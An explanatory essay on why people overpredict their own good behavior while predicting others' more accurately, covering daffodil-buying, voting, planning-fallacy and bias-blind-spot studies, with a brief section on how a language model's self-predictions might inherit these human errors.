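# Why people misjudge themselves more than others, and which of the causes a language model could inherit

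## How predictions about oneself and others are tested against behavior

People tend to predict that they will behave better than they later do, but they predict other people's behavior in the same situation more accurately. Social psychologists often call this the "holier-than-thou" effect, and have found it in charitable giving, voting and cooperation with a stranger, mostly among American university students. It is related to the better-than-average effect, in which most people rate themselves above their group's average, for instance as drivers or leaders. Researchers disagree about why people misjudge themselves in particular, and their explanations range from vanity to a mistake about what counts as evidence.

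The dispute has recently extended to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher can ask a model what it would do in some situation, much as an experimenter asks a student. Because models learn from text that people wrote, they might pick up the human error if it comes from habits that show up in writing. It is much less clear what would carry over if the error comes from consulting one's own inner states or from wanting to look good.

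A *self-prediction* is a forecast of one's own behavior, and a *peer prediction* is a forecast of what another person, or people in general, will do in the same situation. The *self-other gap* is the difference between the two.

### Why two numbers are not enough

Suppose 83% of the students in a lecture hall predict that they will buy a flower for charity, but on average the students predict that only 56% of their peers will. Both figures describe the same group, so at least one is wrong, but the figures alone don't show which. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, note that people might be right about themselves and too cynical about their peers, or right about their peers and too charitable to themselves. *I Eat Healthier Than You*, a paper on food choices, adds the possibility that people are wrong about both.

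A little algebra makes the point. Call the average self-prediction S, the average peer prediction P, and the rate at which people actually do the thing A. Then

S − P = (S − A) − (P − A)

The self-other gap is the error about oneself minus the error about peers. If people predict a rate of 83% for themselves and 56% for their peers, the gap is 27 points whatever the actual rate is. All of the error is about the self if the actual rate is 56%, and about peers if it is 83%. The experimenter therefore has to measure the actual rate to find out which predictions are wrong.

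Counting how many people act also avoids a weakness in the better-than-average effect, which is that most people can be above average if the average is a mean. If nine people out of ten give $5 and the tenth gives nothing, the nine have given more than the mean of $4.50 and would be correct to say so. Dye (2010), in *Science Behind 'Holier-Than-Thou'*, a column for ABC News, treats the average as the median and so argues that most people can't be above it. Predictions of a yes-or-no act don't have this problem, because if people are right about themselves, the average of their self-predictions must be close to the share who act.

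Experimenters describe a situation to a group of people and ask them to predict what they and their peers would do in it. Later, they put either the same people or an equivalent group from the same population in the real situation and record how they behave. Testing the same people lets experimenters compare each person's prediction with what that person did, but making the prediction may change the behavior. Someone who has said they will do a good deed, for example, may feel bound to do it. Testing a separate group avoids this problem.

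### Daffodils, a Prisoner's Dilemma and an election

Every year students at Cornell University sell daffodils to raise money for the American Cancer Society. About a month before one of these drives, according to Dye, Nicholas Epley asked about 250 students in a classroom whether they would buy one and what their fellow students would do. After the drive, the researchers asked who had bought one. The journalist Benedict Carey gives the interval as five weeks and confirms that the same students answered both times.

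Epley and David Dunning also used a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray. Each player earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. In another study, they asked eligible voters in a large psychology class whether they would vote in a US presidential election. Each student then gave some facts about themselves to another student, who predicted whether the first would vote. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives the results of all three studies. The errors in the last two columns are calculated from those results by subtraction.

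| Behavior | Self-prediction | Peer prediction | Actual rate | Error about self | Error about peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a charity daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% | +40 points | +13 points |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% | +23 points | +3 points |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% | +29 points | +6 points |

In these three results, most of the error is in people's predictions about themselves, and cynicism about others plays no part. Predictions about peers were, if anything, too generous. For the daffodils they were 13 points too high, which is hard to reconcile with Carey's description of such predictions as "dead-on accurate". Sampling error doesn't seem to explain the difference, since it would be about 6 points either way on the 43% if roughly 250 students also answered after the drive. Because people overestimated both themselves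 and their peers, the self-other gap (27 points for the daffodils) understates how wrong they were about themselves (40 points).

The "actual" rate of daffodil buying is only what students reported afterwards, and nobody checked it against sales. Students who wanted to seem generous might have claimed a purchase they never made. If so, the true rate was below 43%, and both kinds of prediction were further off than the table shows.

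Two more experiments used the same approach. *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (Cornell University News Service, 2001) describes one in which students received $5 for taking part and could give some of it to charity. They predicted that they would donate about half and that others would donate about $1.80. The average donation was $1.53. This is much weaker evidence than the daffodil experiment. The news service reported a total of $19.89, which at $1.53 each means thirteen donors. If one of them had given about $3.50 more, the average would have matched the prediction about peers. The error in students' predictions about themselves, around 90 cents per person, is more robust, but it also comes from a sample of thirteen.

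In the other experiment, students could do a long and unpleasant task themselves or leave it to someone else, who was either another student or a 10-year-old girl. Many predicted that they would take it on, especially to spare the girl. Most of those who faced the real choice took the easier job, and they were just as likely to do so when the girl would be left with the work. People therefore overestimated both how generous they would be and how much their choice would depend on who the other person was.

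The voting study probably comes from a second article that Epley and Dunning published in 2006, *The mixed blessings of self-knowledge in behavioral prediction*. Dunning's 2013 summary labels both it and the Prisoner's Dilemma as Study 2 of the 2000 article, which can't be right for both. Critcher and Dunning (2013), in *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness*, credit the Prisoner's Dilemma and the charity studies to the 2000 article. That article's abstract lists four studies of prediction, followed by two on base rates, and the daffodils, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the $5 fee and the unpleasant task account for the four. Dunning (2006), in *Strangers to ourselves?*, credits a list of such findings, including voting, to the two articles jointly, which is consistent with this inference. Dye's column is harder to reconcile with it, because he reports a voting result alongside the daffodils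 as if both came from one article. He also gives different figures (84% for the self, 67% for peers and an actual 68%), but either way the error about the self is large and the error about peers is small.

### How the wording of the peer question matters

A self-prediction is always about one person, while a peer prediction is often about a percentage of people, and this difference alone can change the answer. Critcher and Dunning told 91 Yale undergraduates about a supposed survey of academic honesty among more than 41,000 students. Some estimated what percentage of the students surveyed had been honest. Others estimated how likely it was that one randomly selected student, with the initials LB, had been honest. The answers should have been the same, since the undergraduates knew nothing else about LB. The average estimate was 48% for the whole population and 62% for LB.

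If people predict better behavior from any single person than from a group, some of the self-other gap found in questionnaires may have nothing to do with the self. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the wording effect at Yale was about 14 points and the gaps in the table run from 20 to 27. Peers in the voting study were also judging a particular student they knew something about, and their predictions were still 23 points below the self-predictions. A careful experiment would still compare predictions about oneself with predictions about one other person rather than a group.

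### Level error and ranking accuracy

Everything so far concerns *level error*, the distance between the average forecast and the actual rate. Forecasts also differ in *ranking accuracy*, which is how well they separate people who will act from those who won't. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, r, between each person's forecast and what that person did. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts match behavior perfectly in ordering and spacing, and 0 means they carry no such information.

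Forecasts can have a large level error and still correlate perfectly with behavior. Suppose six of ten students will vote, and those six each put their chance of voting at 100% while the other four put theirs at 75%. The average forecast is 90% and the actual rate is 60%, so the level error is 30 points, but the forecasts separate voters from non-voters perfectly and r is 1. An observer who gives every student a 60% chance has a level error of zero, but those forecasts don't distinguish voters from non-voters. Adding the same amount to every forecast changes the level error but not the correlation. Level error matters to a charity deciding how many daffodils to order, while a campaign deciding whom to telephone on election day needs an accurate ranking.

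The table doesn't show whether people who overstate their chances across the board still know better than anyone else whether they will vote. Dunning tested this in one of the voting studies and found only a tiny advantage. Self-predictions correlated with actual voting at r = .51, while predictions by peers who had just five pieces of information about the person correlated at r = .48.

Dunning reads this as peers matching people's own accuracy, which is fair given the numbers. But the facts that peers received in the voting work included how interested the person was in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won. The person whose vote was being predicted had reported these inner states, so the peers were not relying on outside observation alone. They used this small sample of the person's self-knowledge about as well as the person did, and added less optimism. The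 result is evidence against the idea that people have much more private information about whether they will vote, but it does not show that introspection is useless.

People who overestimate how well they behave can still be right about how they compare with others. *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, a study of how far people restricted their behavior during the Covid-19 pandemic, found a rank correlation of .55 between the difference people saw between themselves and their peers and the actual difference. Those who thought they were being more careful than others generally were, but by less than they believed. In some cases the usual pattern reverses and people judge themselves more accurately than they judge others, notably over private doubts and feelings.

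### Four explanations

The three numbers show where the error is but not what causes it. Psychologists have proposed at least four causes, each of which would raise self-predictions above the actual rate.

A base rate is the share of a population that behaves in a given way in a given situation. According to the *neglect of population base rates* account, people use what they know of this share when they predict others' behavior but disregard it when they predict their own, as Epley and Dunning's final two studies suggest.

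The *introspection illusion* is the habit of giving too much weight to one's own inner evidence, such as a sincere intention, while discounting one's own behavior and other people's inner evidence. The idea gets some support from *Self-knowledge* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004), which holds that introspection gives no direct access to many mental processes.

*Situational neglect* means leaving the pressures and constraints of a situation out of a forecast. In *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own*, Jarrett (2012) summarizes experiments by Emily Balcetis and Dunning in which people did this when predicting their own behavior but took the situation into account when predicting other people's.

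*Self-enhancement*, the wish to see oneself favorably and the distortions in judgment it produces, is the explanation most people would think of first for why people overrate themselves. Dunning argued in 2006 that much overrating happens without it, among people who are sincerely trying to judge themselves accurately.

These causes can work together and are not always easy to separate. Epley told Carey that the gap between how he thinks he will behave and how he does behave depends on how well he simulates the situation, and that intentions guide the simulation. In this account, something very like the introspection illusion causes situational neglect.

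### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. For each passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers so that the token that came next would have had a higher probability. After trillions of tokens, the result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given and has no settled character. If the text is the opening of an angry letter, it writes more of the angry letter. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant with a set manner and set values. Developers train it further on sample conversations and reward the answers that they, or other people and models acting as judges, rate highest. When an assistant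 writes "I would give the money back", the sentence may come partly from the many people who wrote similar things about themselves and partly from developers who rewarded a decent-sounding reply.

The three-number design carries over fairly directly to a language model. A researcher can ask the model what it would do, ask what AI assistants in general would do (a *generic-agent question*), and then put the model in the situation and observe what it does. The model is easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can run it through the same situation several hundred times from the same starting point and compare its self-prediction with its own actual rate. Each student decides only once whether to buy a daffodil, so an actual rate exists only for the whole class.

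## Neglect of population base rates

If an observer knows only that a student attends Cornell, the best forecast of whether she will buy a charity daffodil is the base rate among Cornell students. If she also says she means to buy one, the forecast should rise, but only as far as stated intentions have predicted buying in the past. According to the base-rate account of the self-other gap, people forecast others' behavior in roughly this way, but forecast their own from personal evidence without starting from the base rate.

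### How a forecast should use the base rate

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department on improving experts' forecasts, gave a rule for combining the two kinds of information:

forecast = base rate + weight × (personal estimate − base rate)

The personal estimate is what the forecaster would predict from the evidence about this one case. The weight is between 0 and 1 and depends on how well that kind of evidence predicts outcomes.

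Kahneman and Tversky give the example of an editor who likes a manuscript and guesses that it will sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The editor thinks that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Since guessing would be right 50% of the time, they rescale this to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and use it to weight his guess against the average. The forecast becomes 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If the editor's impressions had nothing to do with sales, the weight would be 0 and he should predict 4,000 for every book. He should keep his forecast of 12,000 only if his impressions predicted sales perfectly.

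An editor who follows this rule will hardly ever predict a runaway success. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged this apparent defect, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly marking many ordinary ones as exceptional. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their full procedure, though the statistics behind it are standard.

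Suppose a student thinks that 56% of her peers will buy a daffodil (the average peer prediction at Cornell), and her own intention makes her feel 90% sure that she will (a figure chosen only for illustration). If she gives her intention a weight of 0.3, she would put her own chance at 66%. A weight of 0.8 would raise that to 83%, which matches the Cornell students' self-prediction.

However, giving too much weight to personal evidence makes people too optimistic on average only if that evidence leans the same way for almost everybody. If it pointed above the base rate for some students and below it for others, the errors would roughly cancel and the average forecast would be about right. Kahneman and Tversky describe this two-sided error, in which high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low. Two-sided errors alone can't explain why the average forecast is off by 20 to 40 points.

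A student's intention to buy a daffodil is weak evidence that she will, because 83% of students predicted they would buy one and only 43% did. Even if every buyer had said yes beforehand, only 43 of every 83 students who said yes, or 52%, would have bought one. A sincere "yes" therefore raised the chance of buying by at most nine points over the base rate of 43%. To use her intention properly, a student would need to know how it compares with other students' intentions, which she can't see. The introspection illusion explains why people trust their own intentions so much, while base-rate neglect explains why they don't then lower their forecasts.

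### What the error costs

The daffodil figures also show how much accuracy people lose. Imagine giving every student the same forecast, p, and scoring it by mean squared error. For each student, take the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for buying, 0 for not buying), square it, and average the squares. If a share A of the students buy, then

mean squared error = A(1 − A) + (p − A)²

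The first term is 0.245 when A is 0.43. It remains even if the forecast equals the actual rate, because some students buy and others don't. The second term is the square of the level error.

| Forecast given to every student | Squared level error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (self-prediction) | 0.160 | 0.405 |
| 0.56 (peer prediction) | 0.017 | 0.262 |
| 0.43 (actual rate) | 0 | 0.245 |

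Replacing the self-prediction with the peer prediction removes about nine-tenths of the avoidable error.

This is a simplification, because the students answered yes or no about themselves rather than giving probabilities. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the mean squared error is the share of students who were wrong. Since 83% said they would buy and 43% did, at least 40% were wrong, so the score is 0.40 at best, about the same as predicting 0.83 for every student. If the answers had no connection with behavior, the score would be about 0.55.

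### Base rates that people know and do not use

This mistake doesn't seem to come simply from not knowing the base rate, since the same students predicted their peers' behavior fairly accurately. Epley and Dunning tested this directly in the last two experiments of their 2000 article, in which participants had base-rate information. Participants used it to predict other people's behavior but hardly used it to predict their own.

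Some difference of this kind is correct. The rule can also take the form

forecast = (1 − weight) × base rate + weight × personal estimate

Suppose someone learns that people gave $1 less to charity than she had thought. She should lower her forecast for a stranger by the full dollar, but her forecast for herself by less, because she has other evidence about herself. If that evidence deserves a weight of 0.5, she should lower her self-prediction by 50 cents. If she lowers it by only 10 cents, she is giving the evidence a weight of 0.9. A self-prediction that hardly moves implies a weight close to 1, which would suit someone whose self-predictions were nearly perfect, but the level errors show that most people's are not.

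Such information can also change what people do, which is a further reason for them to apply it to themselves. Jin (2026) found that the size and variability of other people's donations affect how much people then give. Someone who learns that her peers gave little may give less as a result.

People may never look at the base rate, or they may read it and then leave it out of the forecast. Emily Balcetis (2009) studied attention by tracking people's eye movements to base rates as they made social predictions. Eye tracking can show that someone skipped a figure, but not how much weight they gave to one they read. Better evidence about weight comes from people who plainly knew the relevant figures.

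Erik Helzer and Dunning (2012) compared students' forecasts of their own upcoming exam scores with a peer's forecast for each student. The students gave more weight to their aspiration level, the score they were working toward, while the peers gave more weight to past achievement. This difference accounted for the peers being less optimistic and so more accurate on average. Both sets of forecasts correlated equally well with the actual scores. Dunning later summarized the result as people giving too much weight to aspiration when predicting for themselves and appropriate weight to past achievement when predicting for others.

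Having little other information does not seem to fully explain why peers rely on a person's previous exam score. Helzer and Dunning also asked the same participants which information was more useful. Participants considered past behavior more diagnostic when they were predicting another person, but considered their own aspirations more valuable when another person was predicting them. A shortage of facts doesn't explain this difference in what they counted as good evidence.

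A past exam score, however, is a *personal base rate*, a record of how one person has done before, whereas the share of students who buy daffodils is a *population base rate*, a record of what other people have done. The exam study shows that people underuse personal base rates. This makes it more plausible that they also neglect population base rates, but doesn't demonstrate it. The same is true of a study of bridge players.

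In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons (2013) asked competitive bridge players at a local club to predict their results before each session for two months. They learned their actual results after each session. Bridge is a good test because players get frequent, objective scores. The players knew how good they were relative to the others, and their memory of past results was unbiased. They still made overconfident predictions, and weaker players overestimated by more. Feedback on the accuracy of their predictions didn't eliminate the overconfidence.

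The weaker players' overconfidence is ambiguous on its own. A weak player who predicted an average score for the club would also be overconfident, because she relied too much on the population base rate and too little on her own record. But strong players who did the same would be underconfident, and the two errors would offset each other, so this mistake can't explain why the group as a whole was overconfident. Simons suggests that people are simply optimistic and expect to do better this time. The players had the relevant figures, so ignorance of them can't be the explanation.

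People don't always handle base rates well when they judge others, either. Kahneman and Tversky describe earlier experiments in which people confidently predicted a stranger's occupation from a brief and unreliable description of his personality. *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgments via base rate intrusion*, which reports data from 5,138 participants, found the opposite mistake: people relied on differences between social groups, such as those of gender or race, when they should have set them aside to judge a specific individual. Neither finding contradicts the claim that people give the base rate less weight for themselves than for other people in the same situation.

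Kahneman and Tversky suggest that knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, can hide the relevance of what happened in similar cases. This might explain why people neglect base rates when judging themselves, since nobody knows a person's case better or is more involved in it than that person. If detailed knowledge were enough, observers should start to ignore the base rate once they learn some particulars about a person. But in the voting study, peers who read other students' answers about the election still came within six points of the actual turnout. Those peers knew far less about the students than people know about themselves, so the result doesn't refute the idea, but it does suggest that involvement matters as well as information. Moore and Small (2007) also start from the fact that people know more about themselves than about others, and derive both better-than-average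 and worse-than-average effects from it.

### The inside view and the planning fallacy

People's tendency to set aside distributional evidence is best documented in their predictions of how long tasks will take. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished an "internal" approach to prediction, which relies on the details of the case at hand, from an "external" one, which relies on how similar cases turned out. Psychologists now usually call these the *inside view* and the *outside view*. To predict how long a house renovation will take, someone taking the inside view thinks about the plumber, the tiles and the kitchen, while someone taking the outside view finds out how long such renovations usually take.

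The inside view tends to produce estimates that are too short, because a plan finishes on schedule only if nothing goes wrong. Each possible delay may be unlikely even when the chance of at least one delay is high. If there are ten independent risks of 5% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A planner who considers the risks one at a time can reasonably dismiss each one and still be late. Overlooking the combined risk makes estimates too short, whereas overweighting personal evidence could by itself make them too short or too long.

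Kahneman and Tversky called the result the *planning fallacy*: people underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often seen similar projects run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo near the end of their honors theses. Each student predicted when they would submit, and the course coordinator recorded when they did. The coordinator's records are a more reliable measure of behavior than the self-reports in the daffodil study.

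On average, the students predicted they would take 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given as their most accurate guess. Buehler and colleagues also asked when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met their own worst-case date. Almost all of the error came from finishing late. The average miss, counting early and late finishes alike, was 22.6 days, barely more than the average delay of 21.6. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later, so they understate how late the students were.

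Students know that they tend to finish late. In a classroom survey, they told Buehler and colleagues that they had finished about two-thirds of their previous projects later than expected. But when students in a later study in the same article thought aloud while predicting, they mostly talked through how the coming task would go. They also explained earlier delays in ways that made those delays seem irrelevant to the next task. For example, an academic who failed to get through a briefcase of work because the in-laws were visiting can conclude that this weekend will be different because the in-laws are away.

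In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues told some students to connect their past experiences with the prediction they were about to make, and the optimistic bias disappeared. The instruction gave the students no new facts about themselves, so this is strong evidence that failing to use their own record contributes to the error. The experiment does not show whether considering other people's results would have the same effect.

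Observers made the opposite error. When Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict how long someone else would take, these observers drew more on that person's past experiences and overestimated the time. They may have relied on past experiences because they knew little about the other person's plans and so had less to build a story from. Taking the outside view protected observers from optimism in this case, but it evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

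*Backward planning*, a later study of how to make such estimates more realistic, notes that researchers have since found the same underestimation in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. Not all researchers attribute it to neglect. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people underestimate because the pleasure of expecting an easy task outweighs the average harm from planning badly. It cites experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the bias and paying them for fast completion made it worse. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because people paid to be accurate also have a reason to look up how long things took last time. Kahneman and Tversky had already allowed for wishful thinking as a partial cause, but observed that the fallacy often appears even when underestimating is penalized.

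The strictest remedy is to drop the inside view altogether. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects have taken and ignoring anything special about the present one. In terms of the rule, this sets the weight on personal evidence to zero. For the Waterloo students, this would have discarded a lot of useful information, because their predictions correlated with their actual finishing times at r = .77 and so could account for about 59% (r²) of the variation in those times.

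A correction can instead increase every estimate by the same percentage, which changes the average estimate but not the ranking or the correlation with actual times. Dunning reported in 2006 that Microsoft routinely added 30% to its software developers' time estimates, and 50% if the work involved a new operating system. The Waterloo students would have needed to add about 64% for their estimates to be right on average.

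### Whether private knowledge earns its weight

One defense of self-predictions is that people know things about themselves that no statistic contains, so they should give the base rate less weight for themselves than for a stranger. The thesis study supports this defense, since its correlation of .77 is too high to ignore. But using this knowledge makes predictions more accurate overall only if it improves ranking accuracy by enough to make up for the level error that comes with it.

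The voting results allow a rough answer. If 61% of students vote, giving everyone a forecast of 0.61 produces a mean squared error of 0.61 × 0.39, or about 0.238. Forecasts that separate voters from non-voters can reduce this by a share of up to r². A level error then adds its own square. The smallest mean squared error that a set of forecasts can achieve is therefore

A(1 − A)(1 − r²) + (level error)²

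The correlations from the voting work were .51 for self-predictions and .48 for informed peers' predictions. The level errors were 29 and 6 points, respectively.

| Forecast | Gain from ranking | Cost of level error | Lowest possible mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | 0.062 | 0.084 | 0.260 |
| Prediction by an informed peer | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.187 |
| 0.61 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.238 |

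On these figures, the students would have scored better if they had ignored everything they knew about themselves and forecast the actual rate, or even their peers' average forecast of 67%, which would have scored about 0.242. Their advantage over the peers in ranking improved their score by 0.007, but their extra level error worsened it by about 0.080, more than ten times as much. The calculation is imprecise because Dunning doesn't say that the correlations and the averages come from the same voters, and because the formula assumes that the forecasts were spread out in the ideal way, which real forecasts rarely are. But the difference is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the figures were quite imprecise.

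The subtitle of Epley and Dunning's 2006 article on self-knowledge, "Enhanced discrimination but exacerbated bias", describes this trade-off, but it is avoidable. Subtracting 29 points from every self-prediction could have reduced the error to as little as 0.176, slightly below the peers' 0.187. The defense is right that private knowledge has some value, but that doesn't justify starting the forecast from it and never consulting the base rate.

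A person who wants to start from the base rate still has to choose which one to use. Kahneman and Tversky call the group of comparable cases the *reference class*. Narrowing the class excludes cases unlike the person's own but may leave too few for a reliable average. (Critcher and Dunning found that it also matters whether the question is about one random member of the class or the whole class.) A student who has bought a daffodil in each of the past three years can fairly say that the rate for all Cornell students doesn't apply to her, because she belongs to a narrower class, perhaps 83% of whom will buy one again. But only 43% of all students buy one, so no more than about half of them could belong to a class like that.

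## The introspection illusion

The introspection illusion has two parts. A person has inner evidence, such as an intention, a feeling or a sense of being fair, and trusts it too much. For example, a student who means to buy a daffodil knows something about herself that her classmates don't, and her intention is some evidence of what she will do. She goes wrong only if she treats it as much better evidence than it is.

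*Introspective access* is information about one's own states that comes from those states, rather than from watching one's behavior or from general theory. Kahneman and Tversky's rule separates this access from trust in it, because inner evidence is used to form the personal estimate and trust determines how much weight that estimate gets. Access does no harm if its evidence gets the right weight.

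People also sometimes feel that they have looked inward and found the reason for a choice when they have only guessed at a plausible one. A language model that learned to write like these people might sound just as sure, however much access it had to the causes of its own answers.

### Reports about causes

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their judgments. People may not notice what influenced them, may not notice their own response, or may notice both but miss that the first caused the second. In the best-known example, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but they didn't mention its position when they explained their choice.

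Nisbett and Wilson published another experiment the same year, in which college students watched a video interview with an instructor who had an unfamiliar foreign accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant, so his manner had changed how they heard him. The students believed the reverse, that his accent had affected how much they liked him.

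Trying harder to introspect doesn't seem to help. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) describes a later version of the experiment in which researchers told some participants to introspect while they formed their impressions. These participants were just as biased as the others and no more aware of it. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, who named the introspection illusion, conclude that people can accurately report their thoughts but often can't observe the processes that produced them.

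Wilson and Dunn attribute most of the limits on people's access to their own minds to the way the mind is built, and only some to people pushing unwelcome thoughts away. They cite an experiment in which joggers who had just finished a long run overestimated the steepness of a hill when they described it in words, but could still set a tilting board to match it accurately. The joggers' visual system had information that their verbal judgment lacked, and they had no obvious motive for keeping it out.

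Some of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. They cite an experiment in which people who believed they had taken a pill tolerated stronger electric shocks, yet mostly denied that the pill had affected them. A commenter on *The limits of introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked up the original 1966 article and found nothing in it about what participants thought the pill had done. Nisbett and Wilson had relied on unpublished data for the denials.

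*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticizes Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective and disputes one of their main arguments. Nisbett and Wilson had noted that participants often explain their own behavior the same way outside observers do, and took this as a sign that participants have no special access to their cognitive processes. But a man who orders soup because he is cold may know his reason from the inside, even if someone watching him shiver would give the same explanation, so agreement with observers doesn't show whether a participant has real access or is guessing well. Few researchers followed up Nisbett and Wilson's article. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, thought it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness research, but knew of no experimental program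 that continued it.

### Four components

Emily Pronin, a psychologist at Princeton, divides the illusion into four components in *The Introspection Illusion* (2009), a chapter in a volume edited by Mark Zanna:

- *Introspective weighting*: people rely heavily on their inner evidence when they judge themselves.
- *Self-other asymmetry*: they don't rely on other people's inner evidence in the same way when they judge those people.
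- *Behavioral disregard*: they pay little attention to their own behavior, though they pay attention to everyone else's.
- *Differential valuation*: they consider their own introspections more informative than another person's, even when they have access to both.

Differential valuation makes the illusion more than a difference in access. People can't normally see into each other's minds, which alone could lead them to judge others by behavior, but Pronin claims they would still do so if they could listen in on another person's thoughts.

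She adds that when people introspect, they can put too much weight on what they fail to find as well as on what they find. Someone predicting her own donation finds a generous intention and trusts it. Someone asking herself whether she judged a colleague fairly finds no wish to be unfair and takes that as proof that she was fair.

### The bias blind spot

The most direct evidence for these components comes from judgments about bias. The *bias blind spot* is people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described several common biases to three groups and asked how strongly they and others showed each one. Stanford students considered themselves less biased than the average American, members of a seminar less biased than their classmates, and travelers at San Francisco airport less biased than the other people flying that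 day.

These were small studies, but the result has held up. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered replications of two of the original experiments, with a total of 969 participants in Hong Kong and the United States. The average gap between ratings of oneself and of others was one standard deviation.

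If the illusion causes this gap, the gap should be smaller for failings that people can notice in themselves. Someone who procrastinates usually knows it, and may even think she is worse than other people because she can't see them doing the same. Pronin, Lin and Ross found no self-other gap for procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long tasks take. Chandrashekar and colleagues, using larger samples, found a gap of about a third of a standard deviation for such failings, which was still smaller than the gap for biases. That difference supports the illusion as a cause, but the illusion doesn't explain why people also flattered themselves about failings they could see.

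The airport travelers also rated how prone they were to comparing themselves with someone worse off when times are hard, a bias people often notice in themselves. They didn't claim to be less prone to it than others. But biases differ in many ways besides how visible they are, so an experiment that changes only the inner evidence is more convincing.

Pronin's chapter describes an experiment in which students at a selective American university read about an invented plan to deduct 20% from the admission scores of applicants from the northeastern United States. Nearly all (91%) opposed it, wherever they came from, but the northeasterners also found it irritating to read. The materials were on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that the color had been annoying people. Northeasterners who heard this could blame the color for their irritation, and they rated themselves as less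 biased than northeasterners who hadn't heard it. The remark made no difference to the other students, who had no irritation to explain. The test is ingenious because the remark gave students no reason to be more or less biased about the plan, only a different explanation for a feeling. But the effect only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the experiment needs repeating.

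In another experiment, students in northern California voted on invented ballot measures after writing down their thoughts about each one. The researchers randomly attributed each measure to the Democrats or the Republicans, so any tendency to follow a party showed the influence of the label. The label influenced the voters heavily, but they admitted less influence than observers saw in them. Voters who had mentioned their party's position in their notes were more likely to admit being influenced. The observers read the same notes, but the contents didn't predict how much influence they saw.

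People will also admit to bias in general while denying it in a specific judgment. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, had some students estimate how likely various good and bad events were in their own future, while others only imagined making the estimates. Those who had made the estimates were less willing to accept that they might be biased. They remembered trying to be objective and didn't remember any attempt to cheat.

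### Which evidence people consult

In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, Pronin and Kugler (2007) examined what evidence people use to decide whether someone is biased. In their first experiment, 27 people took what they thought was a test of social intelligence, and all were told they had done badly. They thought aloud about whether the test was any good, rated its validity, and then judged whether their score might have biased that rating. Observers saw each person's score and rating and answered the same question. Since everyone had a low score, a harsh rating of the test was the visible sign of bias.

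Another experiment had the same structure, but 32 people rated themselves against the average on various traits, so the visible sign of bias was a flattering self-rating. In both experiments, people thought they were less biased than observers thought they were. The correlations measure how closely each group's judgments of bias followed the visible sign.

| Experiment | People judged | Correlation for observers | Correlation for the people themselves |
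|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a test after a low score | 27 | .48 | .17 |
| Rating one's own traits | 32 | .34 | .09 |

People who condemned the test rated their own bias hardly higher than people who praised it rated theirs, as behavioral disregard predicts. But with only 27 people, a correlation of .17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.22 to .52, a range that includes the observers' .48. The same is true of the trait experiment, where the range is about −.27 to .43. Similar results from two experiments are stronger evidence than one result, but these correlations alone don't establish that people ignore their own behavior.

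To test differential valuation, Pronin and Kugler gave half the observers in each experiment the person's spoken thoughts as well. This made no difference to how biased they thought the person was. They might not have believed what they heard, so Pronin and Kugler asked new observers whether the reports were genuine and accurate. Most said they were, and excluding the reports that observers doubted didn't change the result.

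The observers were arguably right to ignore the thoughts. Only three of the 27 test-takers showed any awareness that they might be biased. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a test-taker is biased, and that biased people notice it one time in nine. Hearing no sign of bias should then lower the chance to

(0.6 × 8/9) ÷ (1 − 0.6 × 1/9) = 57%

This formula assumes that unbiased people never report bias. By the same calculation, a test-taker who believed she would notice her own bias nine times out of ten would put the chance at 13%. She and the observers have the same evidence, that she felt no bias, and differ only in how much they think it proves. In this case the error is her trust in her own introspection, not the observers' distrust of it.

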